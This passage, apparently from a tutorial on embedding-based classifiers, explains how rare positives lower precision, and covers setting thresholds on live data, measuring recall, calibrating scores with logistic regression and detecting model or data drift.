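A direction can pass all these checks and still be impractical for finding something rare, as in the earlier example of fraudulent emails. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positives and 1% of negatives, and one item in 1,000 is positive. Out of 100,000 items, it would flag 90 positives and 999 negatives, a precision of 8.3%. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, its precision would be 98.9%.

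For half the flagged items to be positive at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 3,300 negatives, even if the classifier flagged none of them, because with n negatives and no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

We should set the threshold using items from the stream the classifier will process. When positives are very rare, this takes hardly any labelling. We can score 10,000 recent items and put the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, which flags 0.1% of them. Since nearly all the items are negative, the false-alarm rate can't be much above that. But ten items are a small sample, so the true share flagged could be between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

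Reading the flagged items gives the precision. Recall is harder to measure because the missed positives are scattered among thousands of negatives. In the example with 90% recall, there is only about a 10% chance that a sample of 1,000 unflagged items would contain a missed positive. Collecting known positives from other records is more efficient, though they may be easier to detect than the ones nobody has found. Another more efficient method is to read more of the items just below the threshold and weight them to correct for the oversampling.

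Calibration matters when people use the scores as probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are positive, and likewise for other values. To check this, we can group labelled items by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with its share of positives. If 200 items have predictions near 0.9 and only 120 are positive, the classifier is overconfident.

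A common correction fits a logistic regression with the old score s as its only input:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

This correction requires labelled items from the setting where the direction will be used, but only two numbers need to be estimated. If a is positive, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. The correction won't help if the direction ranks the new items badly, and it becomes inaccurate when positives become more or less common.

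### After a change

A direction built with one embedding model is useless with another, even if both models' vectors have the same number of dimensions, because their coordinates don't correspond. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Some methods transfer a direction between models, but the results can vary widely, as with the jailbreaking probe that scored 0.932 on Qwen and 0.669 on Mistral. It is safer to keep the original labelled texts, embed them with the new model, and rebuild the direction and threshold.

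Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Embedding the same hundred texts every week and comparing each new embedding with its stored copy will reveal this, since their cosine similarity should stay very close to 1 if the model hasn't changed.

Changes in the data are harder to notice. A sudden rise in the share of flagged items could come from more positives or from a new kind of harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, and reading fifty of the flagged items will usually show which. A new kind of positive that the classifier misses may not change that share. Finding it requires regularly labelling items the classifier did not flag, plus another source of cases, such as customer complaints or queries analysts investigate for other reasons.
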